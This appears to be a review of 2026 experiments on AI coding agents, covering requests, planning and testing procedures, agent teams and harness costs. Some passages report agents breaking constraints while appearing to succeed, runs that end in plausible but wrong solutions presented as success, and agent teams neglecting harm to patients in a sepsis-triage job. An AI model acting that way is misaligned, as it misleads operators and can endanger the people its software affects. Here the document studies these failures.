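An operator doesn't need to tell the agent what it can find in the code. Zhou, Chong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *SWE-RPG* on 163 changes to Python and Java projects, keeping the original requests. They used the projects' code, discussions and real fixes to reconstruct what each request had left out, an average of 4.5 points per task. In one task, users of the data-cleaning program OpenRefine complained that importing tab-separated files removed spaces they wanted to keep. They didn't mention that the import of comma-separated files had to stay as it was.

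Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode each attempted every task twice with each of six models. A language model then read the records and judged how much of a correct plan the agent had covered.

| Part of the plan | Claude Code | Codex | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where to edit | 79.7% | 65.6% | 43.8% |
| How to make the change | 64.5% | 49.0% | 31.1% |
| Constraints and how to check the result | 41.6% | 37.1% | 24.8% |

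The agents passed 31.5% of their runs. In most agent-model pairings, the most common failure was missing an unstated requirement, which accounted for 24.5% to 46.0% of all runs. This count is skewed towards requirement failures because the judge attributed each failure to the earliest stage that went wrong. If an agent misunderstood the request and also wrote faulty code, the judge recorded only the misunderstanding.

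Coverage is only a loose guide to success. OpenCode covered the least of the plan but had the highest average pass rate, 33.0%, just ahead of Claude Code's 32.8%. An agent can respect a constraint without writing it down, which would leave the judge little evidence of it. Still, all three agents did best on the part of the plan that can be learned from the code and worst on the part that depends on what people want.

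### Telling an agent to ask first

An agent could ask for whatever a request leaves out. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 tasks built from real Upwork freelance jobs that each paid at least $4,000. The agent received an incomplete request and, before starting work, could question a simulated client, a language model that knew the full requirements. The table shows the share of jobs that passed every test.

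| Model | No questions | Questions first | Full requirements from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

Asking questions first recovered more than half of the score lost to the incomplete request, but full requirements were better still. The scores without questions probably exaggerate the harm, because the missing details included how to start the program and how to format its output, and tests fail on mismatches that a human client might easily accept.

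Agents often don't ask clarifying questions unless prompted. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gave agents either a full SWE-bench Verified description or a shortened one, with one of three instructions about asking questions. The table shows how often each model failed to ask about a shortened description, then how often it asked needlessly about a full one.

| Instruction | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Llama 3.1 70B |
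|---|---|---|---|
| You can ask if anything is unclear | 44%, 8% | 81%, 0% | 57%, 46% |
| Check that you have everything before you proceed | 42%, 10% | 9%, 24% | 9%, 95% |
| Asking is critical to success | 18%, 3% | 10%, 36% | 6%, 93% |

Firmer wording made all three models miss fewer gaps. Sonnet 4 did so without asking more needless questions, but Llama asked about almost everything. A fourth model, Qwen 3 Coder, never asked questions, whatever the instructions. These models are old, and the figures cover only the first three steps of each run.

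Newer models still fail to ask most of the questions they should. In *CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.5 could ask up to five questions about each of 419 vague programming puzzles, but it asked only 15% of the key questions. A small model, Qwen3.8-27B, asked needless questions on 5% of clear puzzles when run in Claude Code and on 32.5% when run in OpenHands. In both harnesses, it asked fewer than a tenth of the key questions on the vague puzzles.

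Fang and colleagues built a method that writes a program for each of two possible answers to a question and asks the question only if the programs behave differently. With it, GPT-5.5 asked 37% of the key questions, but its pass rate rose only from 62.5% to 64.6%. This gain was much smaller than in the Upwork jobs, probably because most of the details missing from these puzzles are easy to guess or don't affect the tests. GPT-5.5 had already passed most of the puzzles while failing to ask 85% of the key questions. Asking is worth the interruption when a wrong guess is likely and would matter.

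The timing of an agent's questions also matters. In *Ambig-SWE*, the two Sonnet models explored the code first and then asked roughly four questions. When the researchers made questions compulsory, Qwen 3 Coder started by asking and averaged six, including some it could have answered by reading the code. All these experiments used simulated users, who reply at once and never lose patience, so none of them measured how needless questions affect real people.

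An operator can also ask the agent afterwards what it decided. Fang and colleagues had Claude Code with Opus 5 make 40 small changes to Python projects and explain each one briefly. Its replies described 70 decisions but said what the request had left open for only three of them (4%). A plugin that reviews the finished change raised this share to 60%. Just asking the agent to list the decisions that the request left open might bring some of the same improvement. Nobody has tested that, but a similar request worked for Xu and Wu.

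### The vague request, rewritten

Vague requests also turn up in records of real sessions, and their authors often know more than they wrote. The hall manager could fill most of the gaps just by describing what happens on the website:

```
The booking calendar shows evening bookings on the wrong day.

I booked the hall for Friday 12 June at 9 pm, but the calendar shows it on Saturday 13 June. Morning bookings are fine. Each booking should appear on the day the person picked. Don't change or delete saved bookings, or change the confirmation emails. If the fix needs either, ask me first. I'll check by booking 10 am and 9 pm on a Friday. Both should appear under Friday, and last month's bookings should still be there.

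Look through the code before you start. If it doesn't settle something
that would change what visitors see, ask me. When you finish, list
anything you had to decide yourself.
```

No experiment has tested this request as a whole, and the evidence for its parts varies in strength. Stating the expected behaviour has the best support, since unclear goals had the largest effect on whether agents finished in AM-BENCH. Describing the current behaviour matters most for a bug, according to the rough ranking by Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig. The detail about morning bookings also gives the agent a clue, because a fault that appears only in the evening suggests a time zone mix-up.

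Good evidence also supports stating limits. Agents seldom ask about them and can break them while appearing to succeed. The limits should be narrow, because Codex applied Dhuri's broad rule too widely, and a ban on changing any date in the program could make this bug impossible to fix.

The evidence for including a check in a request is indirect. Agents were weakest at working out constraints and checks, but none of these experiments added a check and measured the difference. The main advantage of a check is that the manager can carry it out without reading code or trusting the agent's report.

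Strong evidence supports telling agents to ask clarifying questions when the task description leaves out details that are hard to guess, though some agents then ask needless questions. A few procedures go further by having the agent write a full specification before any code.

The request deliberately doesn't say which file to edit or what the cause might be. An explanation of how to make the fix ranked second among the useful details, but a non-programmer would have to guess at it, and an agent may well follow a wrong guess. File locations are also the detail agents are best at finding themselves. In *Ambig-SWE*, Sonnet 4 passed 67% of the tasks on which it asked for and received file locations and 61% of the rest, while Qwen 3 Coder did slightly worse with file locations than without them.

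## Experiments on procedures: plan first, test first, check the result, divide the work

Operators can tell an agent how to work as well as what to produce. The usual advice is to have it write a plan or some tests before any code, check the result with a tool such as a browser, or split a large job among several agents. In experiments, instructions to follow a procedure have often made little difference to pass rates, and some have lowered them. Procedures have worked better when they gave the agent facts it didn't have, or when the harness carried them out.

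### Good plans, incomplete plans and no plan

Many harnesses already give the model a plan. The built-in prompt of SWE-agent, a research harness, tells the model to find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, change the code, and check the change. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) altered this plan in six ways, removed it in another condition, and compared the results on 497 SWE-bench Verified tasks with four models from 2025. The published version covers 21,120 runs. *WAYPOINT* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026) cites 16,991 runs for the same study, probably from an earlier version.

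All four models fixed fewer bugs without the plan. The drop was small for GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small, a small coding model, and both still went through many of the plan's steps. The drop was larger for the two DeepSeek models, even though they had followed the plan less closely when they had it.

Models did worse with an incomplete plan than with no plan. When the plan left out only the step of reproducing the bug, GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small reproduced bugs less often than they did with no plan, and they fixed noticeably fewer. The models seem to treat a plan as complete, so leaving out a step works like telling them to skip it. DeepSeek-R1's results probably overstate the harm. In 349 of its runs with that step missing, it wrote its tool requests in the wrong format until the harness ended the run, which has little to do with planning.

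Adding sensible steps didn't help either. DeepSeek-V3 fixed fewer bugs when the plan began with running the project's existing tests, perhaps because pages of test output distracted it from the bug. Only repeating the standard plan every five steps helped all four models. This is the closest anyone has come to testing McMillan's idea of reminding an agent of a rule during the session, although here the reminder was about the order of work.

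Each model also fixed 11 to 34 bugs without a plan that it failed to fix with one. Much of that was luck, and when the researchers repeated the runs, the difference remained for 4 to 16 bugs per model. In those cases, the plan had made the model write a test to reproduce the bug, but the test was wrong, and the model kept changing its code to pass it.

In *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (2026), successful runs followed SWE-agent's plan more closely than failed ones, and Liu and colleagues found the same for two of their models. But GPT-5 mini showed a slight tendency the other way. It skipped the reproduction step on easy bugs and fixed them anyway. How closely a run follows the plan therefore partly reflects how hard the bug is, so these results don't show that agents should follow plans more strictly.

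### Asking the agent to plan before it codes

SWE-agent's developers wrote its plan, but operators more often ask the agent to write its own. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on programs that grow over time. It has 36 problems with three to eight stages each, for a total of 196 stages. In one problem, the agent writes a tool that searches Python files, then extends it to other languages, then adds searches by code structure and automatic fixes. The agent starts each stage in a fresh session with only the new requirements and its own earlier code, so a poor early design makes the later stages harder.

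One prompt just told the agent to solve the problem. A second required a written plan before any code, and a third listed sloppy coding habits to avoid. The researchers ran hidden tests and measured two kinds of mess in the code. Erosion is the share of a program's complexity found in very complex functions, and verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicated or needlessly wordy.

| Model | Prompt | Stages passing all tests | Stages passing the core tests | Erosion | Verbosity | Cost per stage |
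|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Just solve it | 11.2% | 60.7% | 0.64 | 0.46 | $0.66 |
| | Plan first | 8.2% | 62.2% | 0.55 | 0.40 | $0.68 |
| | Avoid sloppy code | 11.2% | 57.1% | 0.42 | 0.31 | $0.73 |
| GPT-5.4 | Just solve it | 10.7% | 62.8% | 0.51 | 0.33 | $0.72 |
| | Plan first | 9.7% | 63.3% | 0.39 | 0.30 | $0.83 |
| | Avoid sloppy code | 9.2% | 61.2% | 0.28 | 0.24 | $0.90 |
| GPT-5.5 | Just solve it | 14.8% | 66.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 | $1.51 |
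| | Plan first | 8.2% | 67.3% | 0.29 | 0.25 | $1.61 |
| | Avoid sloppy code | 9.2% | 63.3% | 0.21 | 0.21 | $1.68 |

For all three models, planning lowered the share of stages that passed every test. GPT-5.5 had the largest drop, 13 stages out of 196. On the core tests, which cover only what the requirements state or show, planning added one to three passing stages, which is too few to draw a conclusion from.

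The drop may well be smaller than it looks. Each stage must also pass the tests from all earlier stages, so one early mistake can cause an agent to fail the whole problem. The "just solve it" figures also match the best run that Orlanski and colleagues report for each model, and picking the best run favours that prompt. The safest conclusion is that asking for a plan didn't raise the pass rate and may have lowered it.

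The effect on the code is much clearer. Both prompts reduced erosion and verbosity for every model, and the list of bad habits reduced them more than planning did. With the list, GPT-5.5's erosion fell below the average for 473 human-written Python projects (0.34), and its verbosity came close to their average (0.19), though many of those projects are far larger programs. The prompts mostly made the code cleaner at the start. It then got worse from stage to stage about as fast as without them, except when GPT-5.4 was given the list.

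Neither experiment let a person read the plan, though a large part of the reason for asking for one is that an operator can catch a misunderstanding before the agent writes any code. Felder and colleagues had 16 developers review plans in the ordinary planning modes of Claude Code and Codex, and in a tool that lays out a plan's assumptions and acceptance criteria for comment. With the tool, the developers asked for more changes to the software's behaviour and to how the agent would check it. They felt more in control but took longer. No group skipped planning, so the study can't show whether reviewing a plan leads to better software. Any benefit also depends on people reading the plan, and many developers only skim it.

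### A specification written by a separate agent

An agent that plans at the start can only write down what it already knows or has just read. In *SpecFirst*, Chen, Chang and colleagues (2026) had one agent gather new information before another wrote any code. Their 200 tasks come from ProgramBench, where an agent has to rebuild a command-line program using its documentation and a copy it can run, without seeing the source code.

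The first agent only experiments with the program. It tries empty inputs, conflicting options and deliberate errors, and records what happens in a file with six headings, such as "Error patterns" and "Edge cases". The second agent starts with a fresh context and writes the new program from that file. It can still run the original if something is unclear. The score is the average share of hidden tests passed.

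| Model | One agent | Specification first | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 59.0% | 65.1% | $2.54 to $5.85 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 39.1% | 41.8% | $0.35 to $0.53 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 33.7% | 40.8% | $2.56 to $3.79 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 27.5% | 31.4% | $2.03 to $3.17 |

All four gains are statistically significant and range from 2.7 to 7.2 points. The figures in the paper's abstract, 6.9% to 21.3%, are the same gains as percentages of the starting score. With GPT-5.5, the number of programs that passed at least 90% of their tests rose from 11 to 33.

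GPT-5.5 with a specification cost enough to run the single agent twice. Chen and colleagues argue that a bigger budget wouldn't have helped the single agent, because it always stopped on its own long before reaching its limit. But it might have done better if told to keep exploring, which they didn't test. So the experiment shows that more exploration followed by a written record helps, but not how much of the gain comes from using two agents.

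The researchers also traced 50 failed tests to their causes. In 26 of them, the specification was right but the code didn't match it. In 13 the specification was too vague, in five it left the feature out, and in two it was wrong. The other four failures came from the test environment.

The agent can answer any question about these tasks by running the original program. The same is true when a team replaces an old system. But for a new booking website, most of the missing facts are in the operator's head, so the closer comparison is with the agents that did better after questioning a simulated client.

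### Test first, or a list of tests to run

In test-driven development, a programmer writes a test for the new behaviour, watches it fail, and then writes code until it passes. In *TDAD*, Alonso, Yovine and Braberman (2026) tried this on 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks with Qwen3-Coder 30B, a small open model that they ran on consumer hardware. They focused on breakage, meaning tests that passed before the agent's change and failed afterwards.

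One version of the agent had an ordinary prompt, and a second had instructions to write tests first. A third had those instructions, a short skill, and a text file listing which existing tests exercise each part of the project. A program makes this list by reading the code. After a change, the agent looks up the files it edited, runs the tests listed for them, and fixes whatever fails.

| | Ordinary prompt | Test first | Test first, with the list |
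|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs fixed | 31 | 31 | 29 |
| Tasks where the agent submitted a change | 86 | 75 | 74 |
| Share of existing tests broken | 6.08% | 9.94% | 1.82% |
| Share of changes that broke at least one test | 30.2% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

Alonso and colleagues suggest two reasons why the test-first instructions did harm. The instructions took up space in a small context window, leaving less for the project's code. The agent also attempted more ambitious fixes that touched more files, without knowing which tests those files could affect.

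There is also a simpler reason: a test-first procedure focuses on the new behaviour, so an agent can write a perfect test for a bug, pass it, and still break existing behaviour that the test never touches. The list identifies existing tests that the change might break, and the project's developers had already worked out what those tests should expect.

This result is fragile, though, because nearly all of the difference comes from five tasks with severe breakage, for which Alonso and colleagues give details. Those tasks account for 406 of the 562 tests that the agent broke with the ordinary prompt, 687 of 799 with the test-first prompt, and 12 of 155 with the list. On the other tasks, the agent broke 1.8%, 1.6% and 1.7% of tests, respectively.

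On four of those five tasks, the agent with the list submitted no change, so it couldn't break anything. Submitting nothing may be a sensible response to risk, as the researchers believe, or it may be luck, since each version of the agent tried each task only once. Severe breakage matters to an operator, but these few cases can't show that test-first instructions cause it or that a list prevents it.

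### Why an agent's own tests can mislead it

Test-first procedures also depend on the agent writing a good test. According to *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, a model that writes its own tests may be wrong about the expected answer. The survey also distinguishes a declared test-first procedure from one where the new test ran and failed for the right reason.

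Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, measured how much this matters, again with Qwen3-Coder 30B but on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks. In one condition, the agent submitted a fix and then took up to three more passes to reread the code, run tests and revise. It fixed 36.8% of the bugs, compared with 37.8% for an agent that made one attempt and stopped. It also took more than four times as many steps. Between 78% and 85% of the extra passes changed no code.

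An agent that misunderstands a bug tends to write a test with the same misunderstanding. Before any extra training, only 23.5% of the fixes that passed the model's tests were correct. That figure depends on how many wrong fixes were tested, but it suggests that a passing test can be weak evidence that a fix is correct.

Such tests became more useful when the harness ran each one twice, once with the agent's fix in place and once with the fix removed. If the test passed both times, it did not exercise the bug, so the harness gave the fix no credit and tried elsewhere in the code. This check and search together fixed 52.8% of the bugs, compared with 46.8% for eight ordinary attempts, in about half as many steps. Without the second run of the test, the rate fell to 47.4%. An operator can ask the agent to show that its new test fails on the old code, although nobody has tested that request alone.

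Mohsin and colleagues also gave the agent eight different sets of working instructions, one of them strictly test first. Each set fixed somewhat different bugs, and together they fixed 61.0% of the 500. Eight ordinary attempts together fixed only 46.7% of a 270-task subset, so the different instructions probably add some variety beyond luck. No set worked for every bug, and the agent could not reliably tell which of its eight fixes was right.

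### Test first with stronger models

Both testing experiments used a small model, and Alonso and colleagues leave open whether test-first instructions would hurt the results of stronger models. *From Runnable Code to Shippable Applications* (Liang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to an answer. In that study, agents built 20 web applications from short descriptions, following a procedure that a program controlled.

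First, a model turns the description into acceptance tests. Each test lists the actions a user would take, such as filling in a form and clicking a button, and what should then appear on the page. The user can correct these tests before the coding agent starts. When the agent has built the application, the program starts it, and a second agent carries out the steps in a browser. If a step fails, the coding agent gets a report of what the second agent did and saw, for example that the login form had no submit button.

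With capable models, the testing program raised accuracy by 15.5 to 23.7 points over agents without it. With a weaker model, the feedback was unreliable, and the procedure helped only after a stronger model took over the testing. Among the ways of organising the work compared, building the whole application and then repairing it usually gave the most improvement for the money, but the most capable models did best when they could decide when to test.

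This is good evidence for testing, but weaker evidence for testing first. The comparison agents had no acceptance tests, browser or failure reports, so the gain could come from adding any of these, regardless of when the tests were written. The experiment also differs from a test-first prompt because a separate agent judges the finished application against steps based on the requirements, whereas the agents in the previous experiments judged their own work.

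### A browser tool that added only cost

Mehta (2026), in *Reasoning effort, not tool access, buys first-try reliability in agentic code generation*, found no benefit from giving an agent a browser. In 90 runs, agents followed the same detailed specification to build a shared board where a team posts comments after finishing a project. Mehta checked 14 features in each run and gave each feature 3 points if it worked the first time, 2 if it worked after one message describing the fault, and 1 if it never worked, for a maximum of 42.

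In some runs, the agent had Playwright, a tool for opening the application and clicking through it. Mehta also varied the reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model thinks before it acts. The table shows the Claude Opus 4.7 runs, six per row.

| Reasoning effort | Browser tool | Average score | Perfect the first time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | No | 41.0 | 2 of 6 | $3.06 |
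| High | Yes | 41.5 | 3 of 6 | $4.34 |
| Extra high | No | 42.0 | 6 of 6 | $3.33 |
| Extra high | Yes | 42.0 | 6 of 6 | $5.59 |

The tool raised the cost by 42% at high effort and 68% at extra high effort. Most of the increase came from rereading the conversation, which the tool's screenshots and other output had made much longer.

However, the scores left little room for improvement. At extra high effort, every run without the tool already had full marks, so even a perfect testing tool could only have added cost. At high effort, runs without the tool were one point short of full marks on average. The penalty for mistakes is also small, since a feature that fails and then works after one message keeps two of its three points.

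Mehta replies that the scores at high effort did vary, and that more reasoning effort improved them while the tool didn't. Across all the comparable runs, extra effort raised the number that were perfect the first time from 5 of 18 to 16 of 18. That supports the point about effort, but two perfect runs out of six without the tool and three out of six with it can't rule out a useful effect from the tool.

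The location of the faults better explains the result. Packaging the application with Docker, so that it runs the same way on any machine, failed at the first attempt in 40 of Mehta's 90 runs. Browser testing can't find that fault, because there is no page to open until the package works. It helped a great deal in the experiments by Liang and colleagues, which started from short descriptions and applications with many visible faults. A checking tool is probably worth using when it can detect the mistakes the agent makes, so it helps to find out first where those mistakes are.

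Mehta also concludes that the choice of model mattered most. The three Claude models had nearly the same average total score, between 40.7 and 41.3, while two runs with small Qwen models scored 24 and 37. The conclusion therefore rests on those two runs.

Asking for something the agent doesn't do by default had a clear effect. A single paragraph in the instruction file that asked for a polished, modern design raised the visual rating from 3.0 to 4.7 out of 5. A much longer prompt from another company's agent did no better. However, at extra high effort, only one of six Opus 4.7 runs with the paragraph was perfect the first time, compared with six of six without it. Some of the failures were in dragging cards between columns, which is easier to get wrong in animated, custom-made interfaces.

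### Agents that check less when they work in teams

Operators can also divide a job among several agents. The specification experiment divided the work by stage, and Anthropic's engineers have described a similar arrangement with separate planning and evaluating agents. A more common idea is for a manager to give each agent one piece of the program. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared one agent with a team of a manager and eight coders on two small programming jobs.

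In the first job, the agents wrote a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of the cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient. Those goals conflict. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% of them means treating at least 27 at $4,000 each:

27 × $4,000 = $108,000, or $1,080 per patient

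That is over the limit even before counting the patients sent home, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. The safety score is the share of sepsis cases that the program caught.

Teams made more dangerous choices than single agents. They scored 59 points lower with Claude Mythos Preview, 36 lower with Opus 4.7 and 35 lower with Opus 4.6. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.1, the gap was five points or less. In the second job, a news recommender that had to balance readership against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. So a stronger model isn't reliably safer in a team, and results on one job don't predict results on another.

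To find out why, the researchers had a model read each run's records and note whether any agent had tested the assembled program, noticed harm to patients, and tried to fix it. Agents in teams did all three less often. Each coder tended to stay within its own piece, even when it saw a problem that a single agent would have fixed. Averaged over the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on the sepsis job, and the gap shrank to four points after adjusting statistically for these three behaviours.

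That adjustment may overstate how much of the gap the three behaviours explain. The model that labelled the runs had each run's final score, so it may have been more likely to label low-scoring runs as neglectful. On the recommender job, the behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models.

The experiment on remedies doesn't depend on those labels. Having a partner, another coder or the manager review an agent's work did not reliably close the gap, even when the instructions told reviewers to look for safety problems. On the sepsis job, telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety didn't work either. A group chat helped somewhat with the two strongest models.

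Making one coder responsible for the whole program's safety, with permission to change any file, worked better, though results varied by model. The most reliable fix was to do this and also have the manager write a safety document before dividing the work. On the sepsis job, teams that did both matched single agents with every model. On the recommender job, they came within a few points of single agents, except with Opus 4.6, where they trailed by eight.

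These scores reflect how agents resolved a conflict between safety and cost, and are not pass rates. Teams that scored lower on safety usually scored higher on cost. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, but ordinary software can fail in a similar way when each part works alone and nobody has run the whole program. An operator who splits a job can at least assign one agent to run the assembled program and let it fix faults in any part.

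## Experiments that change the harness and keep the model

Several procedures helped agents because a harness carried them out. An operator can also replace the whole harness and keep the model, for example by running a Claude model in OpenCode, an open-source harness, instead of Claude Code. In the 2026 experiments on such swaps, pass rates usually changed little, but costs sometimes changed a lot.

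### What differs between harnesses

The best-known harnesses, including Claude Code, Codex, OpenCode and Gemini CLI, all run the same basic cycle of tool requests and results, according to *Context Compaction Theory* (2026). The differences are in the details. Liu and Han compared Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, a deliberately minimal research harness:

| | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode |
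|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Shell, plus tools to read, edit and write files | Shell only | Shell, plus tools to read, edit, write and search files |
| Built-in text sent with every step | 16,600 tokens | 800 tokens | 7,000 tokens |
| When the conversation gets too long | Summarizes it | Stops the run | Removes old tool output, then summarizes |
| When a reply hits the length limit | Tells the model to continue | Did not come up | Doesn't tell the model to continue |

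The choice of tools seems to have little effect on pass rates. In *The Devil Is in the Interface*, Xu, Saghir and colleagues (2026) gave three models the same abilities in six different forms and ran each combination ten times on 65 bugs. Pass rates were similar across the six forms, but consistency and efficiency varied. When the small model Qwen3Coder-30B had simple tools for searching, viewing and editing files as well as a shell, its chance of solving a bug nine times out of nine rose from 2.0% to 9.4%. Agents that wrote short Python programs instead of requesting one tool at a time took 41.6% fewer steps and used 56.3% fewer tokens.

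Strong models can do without some tools. Liu and Han removed Claude Code's editing tools and, in a separate run, its shell. Claude Opus 5 still passed 34 to 37 of the 45 hardest SWE-bench Verified tasks, compared with 35 or 36 with all its tools. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that ready-made tools helped models that were weak with the shell, while models that were good with it cost less to run with the shell alone.

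### Similar pass rates and a suspicious token count

Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models in three open-source harnesses on 50 command-line tasks. They reported tokens per solved task, which is the total tokens used, including on failed tasks, divided by the number of tasks solved.

| Harness | Qwen 3.6 Plus | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48%, 28,000 tokens | 38%, 37,000 tokens |
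| OpenHands | 50%, 841,000 tokens | 46%, 843,000 tokens |
| OpenCode | 50%, 1,148,000 tokens | 46%, 1,547,000 tokens |

The pass rates differ by at most 8 points, or four tasks, and each combination had one run. The token counts differ by a factor of about 40, which is the paper's main result. Vats and Golev suggest that part of this gap could come from how each harness counts tokens, but they consider the ratio valid because Goose reports a total.

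Goose's total is hard to believe, though. With Qwen, Goose solved 24 of 50 tasks and took about 18 turns per task:

28,142 × 24 / 50 / 18 ≈ 750 tokens per turn

That is too little for a harness that resends the whole conversation at every turn. In Liu and Han's runs, even mini-SWE-agent, with its tiny prompt, sent almost 1,400 tokens in its first step. Goose's total therefore almost certainly leaves out most of the text it sent again, and the true gap is probably much smaller than 40-fold.

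The comparison between OpenHands and OpenCode is more reliable because Vats and Golev counted tokens the same way for both. OpenCode used 1.4 times as many tokens per solved task as OpenHands with one model and 1.8 times as many with the other, but the margins of error overlap.

The harnesses also failed in different ways. The researchers classified 14 of OpenHands' 100 runs as ending with a plausible but wrong solution, and none of the other harnesses' runs. Goose tended to stop when stuck. An operator who can't read code may well prefer an agent that gives up to one that reports a false success, even if their pass rates are the same.

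### Swapping the harness or just running it again

Liu and Han tested whether changing the harness affects results more than rerunning the same one. They ran seven models in all three harnesses on the 45 hardest tasks and repeated most of the runs with nothing changed. Swapping the harness changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, the same share as a rerun, while swapping the model changed 26%.

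The table shows how many of the 45 tasks passed, with one number for each run. The last column is the average cost of a run in the most expensive harness divided by the average cost in the cheapest. The two Qwen models ran on the researchers' own machines, so they have no list price.

| Model | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 11, 10 | 15, 13 | 11, 11 | |
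| Qwen3.8-27B | 19 (of 43), 20 | 17, 18 | 17, 14 (of 44) | |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 21, 23 | 22 | 19 | 1.5 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 22, 19 | 20, 18 | 18, 18 | 3.2 to 4.0 |
| HY4-Preview | 23, 24 | 26, 24 | 21, 24 | 1.7 to 2.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 24, 23 | 21, 20 | 27, 27 | 1.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36, 37, 36 | 37 | 38 | 1.1 |

No harness is consistently best. With HY4-Preview, mini-SWE-agent passed five more tasks than OpenCode in the first round, but all three harnesses passed 24 tasks in the second.

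Liu and Han calculate that with 45 tasks, a real 13-point difference would be statistically significant only about half the time. They therefore also ran four of the models on 447 of the benchmark's other tasks, enough to detect a difference of about 5 points 80% of the time. Averaged over the four models, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points, although Claude Code sends about 20 times as much built-in text.

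Even on the larger set, a single run could mislead. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the three harnesses finished within 0.2 points of one another in the first run. In the second, mini-SWE-agent fell 3.4 points behind OpenCode, a statistically significant gap. Over both runs, the gap was 1.8 points and no longer significant. For comparison, Liu and Han cite a company that advertises its harness based on a 2.4-point lead over Claude Code.

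### Why the same work can cost four times as much

A harness affects cost through the length of its built-in prompt, the amount of old material it keeps in the conversation, and the number of steps the model takes. With GLM-5.3-Flash, all three made Claude Code more expensive than OpenCode. Claude Code averaged 88 steps per task and sent about 75,000 tokens per step, while OpenCode averaged 55 steps and sent about 35,000. A solved task cost 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 in OpenCode, with no detectable gain in passes for Claude Code.

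A harness with a short built-in prompt can still use many tokens. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent took 141 steps, compared with 104 for Claude Code, and used the most tokens of the three harnesses.

The cost of a harness also depends on the provider's price for cached input. GLM's provider charges about 29% of the full price and DeepSeek's charges about 3%, so a harness that resends a lot of text costs far more with GLM than with DeepSeek. With Opus 5.5 on the hard tasks, the most expensive harness cost only 8% more than the cheapest.

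### Vendors' harnesses against a neutral one

Anthropic and OpenAI build harnesses around their own models, so those models might perform better in them than in other harnesses. Arjmandi (2026) tested this in *Harness or Model?* on 80 tasks that the models were unlikely to have seen in training, 61 from a company's private projects and 19 from recent programming contests. Each model tried every task twice in its maker's harness and twice in deepagents, which works with models from many companies.

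| Model | Maker's harness | deepagents | Cost per solved task, maker's harness | Cost per solved task, deepagents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 48.8% | 50.0% | $3.10 to $3.79 | $5.07 |
| GPT-5.5 | 55.6% | 54.4% | $2.88 | $3.39 |

Neither difference in pass rate is statistically significant, though the experiment could have missed a gap of several points in either direction. With Opus, the two harnesses nearly tied overall, but Anthropic's did 9 points worse than deepagents on the private projects and 24 points better on the contest problems. Arjmandi noticed this split only after seeing the results, and there were just 19 contest problems, so a new experiment is needed to confirm it.

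The neutral harness was clearly slower. With Opus, its median finished run took 596 seconds, compared with 392 in Anthropic's harness. It also hit the 20-minute limit in 32 of its 160 runs, compared with one run in Anthropic's. Eleven of those 32 runs had already produced a correct fix. They count as successes in the pass rate, but an operator would still have been waiting for the agent to finish.

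The cost figures are less certain than they look. An August version of the paper reported that deepagents cost 2.6 and 1.8 times as much as the makers' harnesses, but Arjmandi's software had counted cached tokens twice for deepagents only. For 1,000 input tokens, 950 of them cached, it recorded 1,950. The corrected ratios are 1.3 to 1.6 for Opus and 1.2 for GPT-5.5.

Arjmandi then checked the totals against what the providers had charged. The OpenAI figures matched to within 4%. About 29% of the Anthropic charges had no matching usage record, because 58 runs ended before reporting their token usage. Depending on which harness those charges belong to, deepagents could have cost from 0.7 to 2.3 times as much as Anthropic's harness. Few comparisons of harness costs include this kind of check, and one would have been useful for the Goose figures.

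### Trimming long sessions

The largest gain from changing a harness appears in *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026), which tested two versions of one harness on 169 SWE-bench Verified tasks with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The plain version kept the whole conversation and stopped the run when the context window was full. The other trimmed old tool output and stepped in when the agent seemed stuck.

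| Context window | Plain version | Trimming version |
|---|---|---|
| 20,480 tokens | 43 solved | 72 solved |
| 43,008 tokens | 76 solved | 87 solved |
| 262,144 tokens | 102 solved | 101 solved |

An agent usually has to read a lot of code before it can change any. In a small context window, early searches and test logs soon fill the space, and runs of the plain version often ended while the agent was still reading. The trimming version started shortening older tool results once the window was half full. It kept the four latest results whole and only the beginning and end of the others. In one run, this cut a result from 26,684 characters to 512. Trimming more than doubled the amount the agent could read before half of its runs would have ended without an edit.

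In the largest window, fewer than 1% of runs came close to filling it, so trimming had almost nothing to rescue.

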